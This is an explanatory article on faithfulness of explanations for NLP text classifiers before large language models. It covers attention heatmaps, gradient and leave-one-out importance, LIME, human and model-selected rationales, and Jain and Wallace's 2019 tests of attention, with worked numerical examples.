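# Faithful explanations in NLP before large language models: rationales and the attention dispute

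## Text classifiers, their explanations and the question of faithfulness

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as spam or not spam for an e-mail, a diagnosis code for a hospital discharge note, or positive or negative for a film review. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, most classifiers of the past decade have been neural networks. These learn their numerical settings from labelled examples and give no reasons for their labels, so researchers have built methods that supply reasons, usually by marking some of the words in the text. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces readers. It can easily be one without being the other, and between 2007 and 2022 NLP researchers working on explanation were largely trying to find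 out which of the two a given method provides.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) includes a film review whose writer wonders after fifteen minutes whether to leave the theatre, sleep or keep watching. The writer stays to the end and concludes "what a waste of time", adding that perhaps he or she is no longer five years old. A classifier gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Several parts of the review could have caused that output. Most readers would name "waste", but the wish to leave the theatre and the remark about five-year-olds would also justify the label. A classifier trained on thousands of reviews may also have relied on something no reader would think of, such as the number 15. The label is correct whichever of these the classifier used, so its accuracy does not help identify the cause.

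### The attention classifier

Jain and Wallace's classifier follows the standard design of roughly 2014 to 2019. It first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of numbers learned in training so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. An encoder then turns each word vector into a second vector that also carries information about the surrounding words. The usual encoder was a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network). One half processes the text from left to right, updating a running vector at each word, and the other half does the same from right to left. The encoder joins the two running vectors at word t to form that word's encoded vector, hₜ.

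A review of 200 words now consists of 200 vectors, and the output layer needs one. The attention layer supplies it. It gives each word a score, turns the scores into attention weights (non-negative numbers that sum to one), and takes the weighted average of the encoded vectors:

sₜ = u · tanh(W hₜ + b)

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

c = Σₜ αₜ hₜ

ŷ = σ(θ · c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The second line is the softmax function. W, b, u and θ are settings that the model learns. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, compared the vector u to a fixed query asking which word is informative. (Their own encoder was a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and they applied attention twice, to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences of the document.)

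The arithmetic is easy to follow on three words. Suppose that the text is only "waste of time", that the scores are 2, 0 and 1, and that the encoded vectors have just two numbers each: (−4, 1) for "waste", (0, 2) for "of" and (−1, 0) for "time". The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, with a sum of 11.11, so the attention weights come to 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. The weighted average is

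c = 0.665 × (−4, 1) + 0.090 × (0, 2) + 0.245 × (−1, 0) = (−2.91, 0.85).

With θ = (1, −1) the output is σ(−3.75), or about 0.02: a confident negative.

Training adjusts all of these settings together, only to raise the probability of the correct label. Any match between large weights and the words that mattered is therefore a by-product.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, and the models that followed it replace the LSTM with a stack of attention layers. Each layer computes every word's vector from several weighted averages over all the words. As a result, there is no single set of weights between the text and the label.

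### From translation to heatmaps

Attention began as a fix for a weakness in machine translation. Neural translation systems of the time compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, from which a second network, the decoder, produced the translation word by word. Their quality fell sharply on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) presented a model that kept one vector for each source word and computed a new weighted average of these vectors before producing each word of the translation. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this change raised the English-to-French score from 17.82 to 26.75 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations.

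The weights could also be displayed as a grid in shades of grey, since each French word had one weight for every English word. The grid for "European Economic Area" shows the weight for "zone" falling on "Area" and the weights for the next French words moving back through the English phrase one word at a time, as French word order requires. Bahdanau and colleagues took such grids to show which source positions counted as more important for each word of the translation. This interpretation has some support in translation, because anyone who knows both languages can confirm that "zone" translates "Area". A film review contains no word that translates the label "negative", so a reader has no comparable way to check a classifier's weights.

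The practice spread anyway. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), a paper on image captioning, described being able to visualise what the model "sees" as an advantage of attention. In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) applied attention to classifying whether one sentence follows from another, and displayed the weights for hand-picked examples. They cautioned that the weights should be interpreted carefully, since their model could also reach an answer by a route that bypassed the attention average. For single texts, the usual display became the heatmap, which shades each word of the input according to its supposed importance. In Jain and Wallace's heatmap of the film review, the conspicuous shading is on "waste".

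By 2016, papers commonly claimed that attention explains predictions, mostly without arguing for it. Yang and colleagues wrote that attention "provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". They showed heatmaps of restaurant reviews with the weight on words like "delicious" and "terrible", and found that the weight on "good" rose with a review's rating while the weight on "bad" fell. This is evidence that the weights respond to context, but much weaker evidence that they account for the label, because it shows only that the weights match a reader's expectations. Their accuracy table gives some reason for doubt. A version of the model that gave every word and sentence equal weight labelled 67.0% of the Yelp 2013 reviews correctly, against 68.2% with learned weights. Most of the accuracy was therefore available without learned weights, although the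 two models were trained separately, so the second may still have relied heavily on its weights.

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) made a similar claim in medicine. In *RETAIN*, they predicted heart failure from the records of about 264,000 patients and held that the largest attention weights identify the visits that contributed to a prediction. They did not think this was true of attention in general, noting that the recurrent encoder in the standard design hinders interpretation. They therefore moved the recurrent networks into the part that computes the weights and left each visit's vector as a simple transformation of that visit's codes. The difficulty is already visible in Bahdanau and colleagues' description of the encoded vectors, each of which contains information about the whole sentence. A large weight at the position of "waste" therefore applies to a vector that may also carry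 information about "leave the theater".

A sentence in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) became the standard citation for the general claim that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace quoted these words as the commonly held view before testing it. They left out the rest of the sentence, where Li, Monroe and Jurafsky wrote that this holds at least for tasks in which the model aligns inputs with outputs, such as translation and summarisation. The shortened quotation was still a reasonably fair report of what the field believed, and Jain and Wallace admitted that one of them had made a similar claim.

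### Gradient importance, leave-one-out and LIME

Only models with an attention layer have attention weights. Other methods measure a word's importance without using the model's internals, by changing the input and recording what happens to the output.

Gradient importance measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change in a word's input. The idea came from image recognition, where *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to map the areas of a picture that affect its classification. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied it to text. If S is the model's score for a class and e is one number in a word's vector, the importance of that number is the absolute value of the derivative, |∂S/∂e|. For "I hate the movie", "hate" had by far the most importance in all of the paper's three models.

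Gradients worked less well on a longer sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In their simplest recurrent model, only the second clause had high gradients. Yet the model classified the whole sentence as very negative and, when given the second clause alone, confidently classified it as positive. The first clause must therefore have determined the negative classification, despite its low gradients. They concluded that a first derivative only roughly approximates a word's contribution and may not suffice in a highly non-linear model.

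Leave-one-out is a cruder method that deletes the word, runs the model again and measures the change in output, |ŷ(x) − ŷ(x without word t)|. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky used a variant, the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label, averaged over all test sentences that contain the word. "Wonderful" scored 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM, 3.3 in a one-directional LSTM and 0.7 in a plain recurrent network. Because their variant keeps the sign of the change, it also identifies words that mislead the model. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive verdict, "bonehead" scored −0.82, meaning the model did better without it.

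The three-word example can show how these measures relate to attention. The gradient column below follows Jain and Wallace's procedure, which holds the attention weights fixed. The leave-one-out column recomputes the weights after each deletion but keeps the other words' vectors unchanged, whereas a real encoder would recompute those too.

| Word | Attention weight | Gradient importance | Leave-one-out |
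|---|---|---|---|
| waste | 0.665 | 0.075 | 0.196 |
| of | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| time | 0.245 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

All three columns put "waste" first and "of" last, but they differ widely on "time", which has a quarter of the attention and hardly any importance on the other two measures. Deleting "time" moves the output further towards negative, from 0.023 to 0.010, because its vector is milder than that of "waste" and dilutes the average. A heatmap of the attention weights would therefore show "time" as a sizeable part of the reason for a label that it slightly counteracts. The numbers are invented, and a trained model may behave better, but the example shows that the formulas don't guarantee agreement between attention and the other measures.

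Neither of the other two measures is a ground truth for judging attention. Leave-one-out fails when a text is repetitive. If "waste" and "leave the theater" would each suffice for a negative label, deleting either one doesn't change the output, so both appear unimportant. Jain and Wallace conceded that neither measure is enough to interpret a neural model. Still, each has a definite meaning, because it describes how the output changes when the input changes, and it is not obvious that an attention weight has one.

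*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes many copies of a text, deletes words at random from each, and records the classifier's output for every copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the words with the largest coefficients as the explanation.

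### Faithfulness and plausibility

At least four methods can pick out the important words in the film review, and they may pick different ones. Researchers took some time to settle on terms for what makes such a set of words good. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) traced the phrase "faithful interpretability" to 1985 and credited the LIME paper with reinforcing it, but they also found "fidelity", "trustworthiness", "accountability" and several other words used for roughly the same idea. The definitions given above are theirs. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They urged researchers to evaluate the two separately.

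Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier used the term in a slightly different sense, calling an explanation locally faithful if it corresponds to the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of the input. This is a requirement on outputs, so two models could meet it equally well while producing those outputs through different processes. Jain and Wallace wanted to know why a model made its prediction. This notion is more demanding and harder to test, since nobody has an independent record of the process to compare with the explanation.

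An explanation can be faithful, or close to it, without being plausible. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that labelled newsgroup posts as being about atheism or Christianity, with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. LIME's explanation for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. These words are not plausible reasons for assigning a text to atheism, but the classifier very probably used them, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts and 99% of those texts belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it revealed that the classifier would fail on posts without such headers.

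In the opposite case, an explanation is plausible but nothing ensures that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems that add a text generator to a classifier and train the generator on reasons written by people. Given the film review, such a generator might well produce "the reviewer calls the film a waste of time". It could produce the same sentence even if the classifier had responded only to the number 15, because its training rewarded resemblance to human reasons and included no check of what the classifier had used.

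A heatmap may or may not be faithful to the classifier. Shading on "waste" is persuasive because a reader would have chosen the same word, whether or not the classifier depended on it. The same holds for a rationale, a part of the input text marked as the evidence for a prediction, such as the words "waste of time" in the review. People can also mark rationales, and these are good evidence of what persuades people, but not of why the classifier output 0.01.

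## Rationales from human annotators to neural models, 2007–2016

NLP researchers first collected rationales to help train classifiers. The label "negative" on a long review doesn't show a classifier which of the several hundred words made the review negative. Annotators have to find such words anyway to choose the label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) therefore proposed, in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, that annotators highlight these words as they read.

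They used a standard collection of 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive. They instructed annotators to highlight words and phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or not to see it, and to mark enough to be convincing without trying to find them all. One of the three researchers annotated 1,800 of the reviews, marking an average of between eight and nine passages in each.

### Contrast examples

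The classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler model than the neural networks of the following decade. It represented a review as a vector x with one entry for each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks, and learned a vector w with a weight for each entry. To score a review, it added up the weights of the words present, which gave w · x. A positive score meant a positive review.

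For every highlighted passage, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review with that passage deleted, which they called a contrast example. Their reasoning was that a good classifier should be less sure of the label once some of the evidence has gone. If v is the vector of the copy and y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, the extra condition on training is

y (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ

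where μ is a margin that they tuned on held-out data. Suppose that the review ending in "what a waste of time" scores −1.4 and that μ is 0.3. The copy without "waste of time" must then score at least −1.1. Deleting the phrase changes only the entries of words that occur nowhere else in the review, so the condition amounts to requiring that these words together push the score towards the correct label by at least μ. As is usual with SVMs, training can break the condition in individual cases at a price.

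With 1,600 training reviews, the contrast examples raised accuracy on 200 unseen reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. When half of the training reviews had highlights, accuracy was 91.7%. Three of the four annotators in a timing study took roughly twice as long per review when they also had to highlight. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) replaced the contrast examples with a statistical model of how each annotator decides what to highlight. With 100 training reviews from each of four annotators, this raised accuracy by three to six percentage points.

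All of these rationales record human reasons. Zaidan and Eisner described them as a way to use what annotators know by introspection about how they classify, and the annotators had never seen the SVM's weights. The trained SVM takes a review without highlights and outputs a label without a rationale. Training on the highlights makes the SVM more likely to use the marked words, but it can still use any others.

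Even as a record of human reasons, the highlights depend on who is reading. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as support for a positive label, and another marked part of the same passage as support for a negative one. The highlights also left out evidence that the SVM could use. An SVM trained only on the highlighted passages did worse than one trained on reviews from which Zaidan and colleagues had deleted those passages. (The test reviews were complete in both cases, so the difference between short training texts and full test texts may account for part of this result.)

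Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016) brought human rationales to neural classifiers in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. Their network learns from human-marked rationales to estimate the probability that a sentence is a rationale. It then represents the document as a sum of sentence vectors, each weighted by that probability. They compared this to attention with human supervision, and claimed that the sentences with the highest probabilities are by construction the ones the model relied on most. That claim is too strong, because a sentence's effect on the label depends on its vector as well as its weight, and low-probability sentences still enter the sum.

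### A generator and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, kept the word "rationale", but their model selects its own rationales and is trained without any human ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, objected to this use of the term because "rationalization" suggests a human intention behind the selection that the model may not have.

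The model has two parts. The first, the generator, takes in the whole text and gives a probability for each possible mask z, a string of zeros and ones with one digit per word. The second predicts the label using only the words whose digit is 1. Lei and colleagues called this second part the encoder, but the later term "predictor" avoids confusion with the encoders of attention classifiers. Researchers now call this design a select-then-predict model.

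Lei and colleagues built two versions of the generator. Both run a recurrent network over the text in each direction, as the attention classifiers did. The independent version then selects or rejects each word separately, while the recurrent version also uses its earlier choices, which helps it select whole phrases.

They wanted rationales that are short, that consist of phrases rather than scattered words, and that suffice for the prediction. The training cost has one term for each of these aims. For a text x with correct rating y, it is

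cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared error of the prediction made from the kept words. The second adds λ₁ for each word kept, and the third adds λ₂ for each switch between keeping and dropping words.

In the main experiment λ₁ was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ₂ was twice as large. At λ₁ = 0.0003, keeping the phrase "waste of time" in the middle of a review adds a penalty of 3 × 0.0003 for the words and 2 × 0.0006 for the switches, or 0.0021. Keeping three separate words requires six switches and adds 0.0045. A prediction that is wrong by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a squared error of 0.01. Keeping the phrase therefore gives a lower total loss unless the scattered words reduce the squared error by more than 0.0024.

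### Why training needs a gradient estimator

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the settings, each in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires a derivative of the loss with respect to every setting. The attention layer allows this because a slight change in a score slightly changes the weights, the average and the output. With a mask, a slight change in the generator's settings either leaves a word's digit as it was or flips it, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the flip, as Wu (2022) explains in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*. Wu treats attention as a way around this difficulty because it replaces the hard choice with a weighted average. But softmax never gives any word a weight of exactly zero, so attention doesn't exclude any words.

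Lei and colleagues kept the hard choice and minimised the expected cost, the average over all masks weighted by their probabilities. This average does change smoothly with the generator's settings. It is far too large to compute, however, because a review of 145 words, the average length in their data, has 2¹⁴⁵ possible masks, or about 4 × 10⁴³. They therefore estimated its gradient from a few sampled masks. Since the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p,

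∇ Σ_z p(z|x) cost(z) = Σ_z p(z|x) cost(z) ∇ log p(z|x)

The right-hand side is again an average over masks, so the program can estimate it by sampling a few masks from the generator, computing cost(z) ∇ log p(z|x) for each and taking the mean. This is the REINFORCE method from reinforcement learning. The predictor doesn't need it, because ordinary backpropagation gives the predictor's gradient for any given mask.

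A one-word example shows that the method is correct on average and why it is noisy. Suppose the generator keeps the word with probability p = 0.5, and the loss is 0.01 if it keeps the word and 0.05 if it drops it. The expected loss, 0.01p + 0.05(1 − p), has a derivative of −0.04, so training should raise p. A sample that keeps the word estimates this derivative as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and a sample that drops it gives −0.05 / 0.5 = −0.10. The mean of the two estimates is the correct value, −0.04, but half of the samples have the wrong sign.

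The noise is much worse with 145 words, because the whole mask gets a single score that doesn't show which words contributed to it. Lei and colleagues acknowledged that searching so many masks is difficult and suggested techniques for reducing the variance. Their own models produced poor rationales early in training and good ones after a few more passes through the data. Four years later, in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) named the variance, and the careful tuning it requires, as the main drawback of the design.

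### The beer reviews

The main experiment used reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where members describe a beer in writing and rate its appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth), taste and overall quality. One reviewer gave five stars for appearance and wrote of "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". A model that predicts the appearance rating should select these words and ignore the reviewer's remarks on aroma.

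McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, had collected about 1.6 million of these reviews and had people label every sentence in roughly a thousand of them with the aspect it discusses. They first tried crowd workers, whose labels matched the researchers' own in only about 30% of cases, a kappa of 0.11 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They then hired two people who could answer some simple questions about beer, and whose labels agreed at a kappa of 0.93. Lei and colleagues used the labelled reviews as their test set, though the labels record only the topic of each sentence, not whether it explains the rating.

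Another problem was that ratings for different aspects were correlated, with an average pairwise correlation of 63.5%, since people who like a beer's taste tend to like its appearance too. Lei and colleagues therefore predicted each aspect's rating from the other four and trained only on the reviews for which this prediction was most wrong, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They left out taste because it remained too closely tied to the overall rating.

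They measured precision, the percentage of selected words that lie in sentences about the right aspect. For comparison, they trained an SVM and an attention classifier on the same task and took each one's highest-ranked words, up to about as much text as the generator selected. All three selected 13–14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
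|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator, independent | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Generator, recurrent | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The generator beat attention on all three aspects, by 7 to 16 points. Some of this lead may come from the penalty on scattered selections, which the attention classifier did not have. A phrase usually lies within one sentence, so a method that selects phrases is less likely to pick words from the wrong sentence. The attention classifier also still used the unselected words, 86% or more of the text, in its prediction, whereas the predictor received only the selected words.

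When it kept few words, a model trained to predict all the ratings together had an error close to that of the best network given the full text. Wu summarises the results as similar performance using, in most cases, no more than 30% of the text.

In a second experiment, the model ranked earlier questions on the technical forum AskUbuntu by their similarity to a new one. Rationales containing about 12% of the words scored 54.6 on mean average precision, which measures how high the truly similar questions rank. The full question body scored 53.0 and the title alone 60.0, so the generator removed much of the clutter, but its rationales were less useful for ranking than the askers' own titles.

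### Faithful by construction

Lei and colleagues required that the selected words "alone suffice" for the prediction, but they did not call their rationales faithful. Later researchers called this property faithfulness. Jain and colleagues argued that the snippet can serve as a faithful explanation "because this was the only text available to the predictor". By 2020, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, the literature accepted a rationale as faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input.

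Suppose the generator reduces the film review to "waste of time". If another word changes, such as the number 15, but the mask stays the same, the predictor receives the same input and must give the same output. We therefore know without an experiment that the number 15 has no influence on the predictor, however complicated its network is.

This argument does not apply to attention weights, because the vectors they average already contain information from the surrounding words. Lei and colleagues mask the words themselves, before the predictor processes them.

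The guarantee holds only if the mask stays the same. The generator's input is the whole review, so changing the number 15 could lead it to select different words, and the rationale would not reveal this. The generator could even determine the label itself and encode it in its choice of words, a failure that later researchers demonstrated in detail. The rationale also does not show which of the selected words mattered, or how. The argument applies only to models built in this way, so it does not help explain a classifier already in use.

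The precision figures compare the rationales with human judgements, so they measure plausibility and are not evidence of faithfulness. A program that picked out every sentence containing "color" or "foam" would probably score well on appearance, even if it were not connected to any predictor. A faithful rationale could also score badly. In the unselected beer data, praise for the taste is good evidence of a high rating for appearance, and a model that used this praise and included it in its rationale would lose precision. Lei and colleagues made such cases rarer by choosing less correlated reviews before training, so that the words useful for predicting a rating were more often the ones a person would consider relevant to it. The 96% precision for appearance therefore shows that, on data prepared in this way, the model usually selects text that a knowledgeable reader would also consider relevant.

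### Training attention on human rationales

If human rationales and a model's attention marked the same thing, people could simply teach a model where to attend. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) tested this on hotel reviews in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*. They trained attention classifiers on only 200 labelled reviews for each aspect of a hotel, all with human rationales, and varied the target used to train the attention weights.

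One classifier learned from the labels alone, with no target for its attention. A second had to bring its attention weights close to the human rationales. Another served as an upper limit and trained on "oracle attention", the attention weights of a classifier that had learned from between 14,000 and 150,000 labelled hotel reviews.

Their own method translates human rationales into attention weights. A network learns the translation from beer reviews, which have enough labels to produce good attention and for which Lei and colleagues' model can generate rationales automatically. The network then converts the human rationales for the hotel reviews into attention weights. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent.

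| Target for the attention weights | Location | Cleanliness | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| Human rationales | 82.1 | 87.2 | 86.4 |
| Translated rationales | 84.5 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| Oracle attention | 85.4 | 92.1 | 92.4 |

Copying the human rationales directly helped a little on location, made almost no difference on cleanliness and hurt slightly on service. Translating them first helped on all three. To match the classifier that used translated rationales, one trained without any rationales needed 800 labelled reviews for location, 3,100 for cleanliness and 1,900 for service. The human rationales therefore contained useful information, but the classifier could not use them well without translation.

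Bao and colleagues also measured the distance between the human rationales and the oracle attention. The average cosine distance, which is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with no words in common, was between 0.52 and 0.59. Translating the rationales into attention weights reduced it to between 0.24 and 0.31. Part of the original distance arises because a rationale gives every marked word equal weight, while attention weights vary. For example, the annotator marked all of "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom", but the translated weights concentrate on "clean", "cleanest", "rooms" and "bathroom".

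Bao and colleagues called the attention "oracle" because it improved accuracy. They did not test whether its large weights fell on the words that determined the classifier's predictions.

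## Two 2019 tests of attention weights as explanations

In 2019, two pairs of researchers independently tested whether the large attention weights in trained classifiers fall on what determines the prediction.

An attention heatmap implies that the heavily weighted words are responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should have two properties. First, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradient-based ones. Second, different weights should produce a different prediction, because otherwise a heatmap of those weights would explain the same output just as well.

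They tested for both properties in seven two-class problems (film reviews, news, newsgroup posts, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries), in question answering, and in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Texts averaged 8 words in the easiest question-answering task and almost 2,200 in one of the hospital tasks. Their main encoder was the bidirectional LSTM. For comparison, they also trained models with an averaging encoder, which passes each word's vector through a small layer separately, so hₜ contains no information about the neighbouring words.

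### Rank correlation with gradients and leave-one-out

The first experiment ranked the words of each text by attention weight and again by gradient importance or leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This statistic goes through every pair of words and checks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

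Identical rankings give a τ of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The average IMDB film review in their data had 179 words, which form 15,931 pairs. A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on about 69% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The table gives the mean τ for some of the datasets, with a range where the predicted classes differed.

| Dataset | Gradients, LSTM encoder | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, LSTM encoder |
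|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Newsgroup posts (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Discharge summaries (diabetes or not) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN news questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

With the LSTM encoder, the correlations are positive but modest, and on the newsgroup posts they are close to zero. The correlation is statistically significant for nearly every IMDB review, but this is a weak result because texts of this length contain so many pairs of words that even a slight tendency to agree will pass a significance test.

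The averaging encoder did much better on the same texts, and a little calculus explains why. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. With the averaging encoder, the derivative of the output with respect to word t is then

∂ŷ/∂xₜ = ŷ(1 − ŷ) αₜ θ · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

The attention weight αₜ is a factor in this expression, so doubling a word's weight doubles its gradient, other things being equal. In an LSTM, word t influences the encoded vectors at all positions, and the derivative becomes a sum over them:

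∂ŷ/∂xₜ = ŷ(1 − ŷ) Σⱼ αⱼ θ · ∂hⱼ/∂xₜ

A word with a tiny attention weight can have a large gradient, because the encoder mixes information about it into the vectors of other words, which also affect the output. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the low correlations.

The high figures for the averaging encoder are thus partly a matter of algebra, and they are not independent evidence that attention explains that model. They do show that τ can come out high on these texts, which matters for an objection that Jain and Wallace raised against themselves. Most words in a long review are irrelevant, and their order in any ranking is close to random, so they could lower τ even if the rankings agreed about the few words that count. Such noise should have affected the averaging encoder too. It should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet these two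 agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. (SNLI was an exception in the comparison using leave-one-out.)

The statistic can also overstate agreement. In the three-word example "waste of time", attention, gradients and leave-one-out all rank the words in the same order, which gives a perfect τ of 1 even though they disagree about how important "time" is.

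Jain and Wallace admitted that agreement might still be strong among the top few words, the ones a reader notices in a heatmap, but it was hard to decide how many words to count. Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, tested this possibility on two sets of film reviews. They first repeated the original experiment and got somewhat lower correlations. They then replaced softmax with a function that sets many weights to exactly zero, and compared only the words with non-zero weights. The mean correlation rose to between 0.72 and 0.83 for gradients and between 0.82 and 0.91 for leave-one-out.

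This result is narrower than the title of their report suggests. It depended on the formula for the attention scores. With the other common formula, the scaled dot product, correlations on one of the two datasets were close to zero for positive reviews and below 0.3 for negative ones. With ordinary softmax attention, the correlations for gradients were only 0.31 to 0.42 when the comparison was limited to the top words. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the attention layer, and the conceded possibility doesn't justify treating heatmaps of the standard layer as faithful explanations.

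### Shuffling the weights

The second experiment tested whether the prediction depends on which words have the large weights. Jain and Wallace encoded a text once, reassigned its attention weights to the words at random, and computed the output again without changing anything else. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in output. Their measure of change was the total variation distance,

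TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

where i runs over the possible labels. With two labels, this is simply the change in the probability of either one.

For the film review containing "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006. The change was similarly small for many other texts, including texts in which a single word had a large share of the attention. In a heatmap of such a text, one or two words would appear to have decided the label, yet moving their weights to arbitrary words made hardly any difference.

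To see how this can happen, write the classifier's output as

ŷ = σ(Σₜ αₜ (θ · hₜ))

Each encoded vector contributes a score, θ · hₜ, and the attention weights only determine how the scores are averaged. If all the scores favour the same label, no set of weights can change it. In the three-word example, the scores are −5 for "waste", −2 for "of" and −1 for "time". All six ways of assigning the three attention weights to these words give an output between 0.02 and 0.17, a negative label. The word "of" has a negative score because an encoder can spread the evidence from "waste" to its neighbours. In a long review, an LSTM can do this at many positions.

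### Searching for a different heatmap

Random shuffles show what typically happens to the output. Jain and Wallace also wanted to know how different the weights could be without changing it, so they searched for what they called adversarial attention. For each text, the search looks for k alternative sets of weights, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that maximise

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + 1/(k(k − 1)) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

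subject to TVD(ŷ(x, α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(x, α̂)) ≤ ε for every i

Here α̂ stands for the original weights. The first sum grows as the alternatives move further from the original weights, and the second grows as the alternatives differ more from one another. The condition keeps every output within ε of the original output. They set ε to 0.01 for text classification and to 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers. In practice they used gradient-based optimisation with a heavy penalty for exceeding ε, and kept the most distant alternative that met the condition.

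JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ m), with m = (α₁ + α₂)/2 and KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ pₜ log(pₜ/qₜ)

The divergence is 0 when the weights are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2 (about 0.69), when no word has weight in both distributions. In that case m is half of α₁ wherever α₁ is positive, and half of α₂ wherever α₂ is positive, so every logarithm in the formula equals log 2.

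Even the three-word example leaves some room for such a search. The original weights are 0.665 for "waste", 0.090 for "of" and 0.245 for "time", and the output is 0.023. Changing the weights to 0.46, 0.54 and 0 gives an output of 0.033, just within the allowed change of 0.01. The JSD between the two sets of weights is about 0.18, and "of" is now the darkest word in the heatmap.

The search has far more freedom in a real review. For the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to other words, notably "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the label. Across their datasets, the search often reached a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69. They found only a weak tendency for it to fail when the original weights were concentrated on one word. Every dataset contained texts where one word had a high weight but a very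 different heatmap gave practically the same output.

### The diabetes exception

In one task, the model had to decide whether a hospital discharge summary had the billing code for diabetes. When it predicted diabetes, the output depended on the attention weights, as a reader of heatmaps would hope. Shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and the search found only alternatives close to the original. When the model predicted no diabetes, very different weights again gave the same output.

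Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words are almost sure signs of diabetes, and that the prediction changes sharply if these words lose their attention weight. The difference between the two classes fits this conjecture. A negative label depends on the absence of such words, which attention weights cannot show because they cover only the words present.

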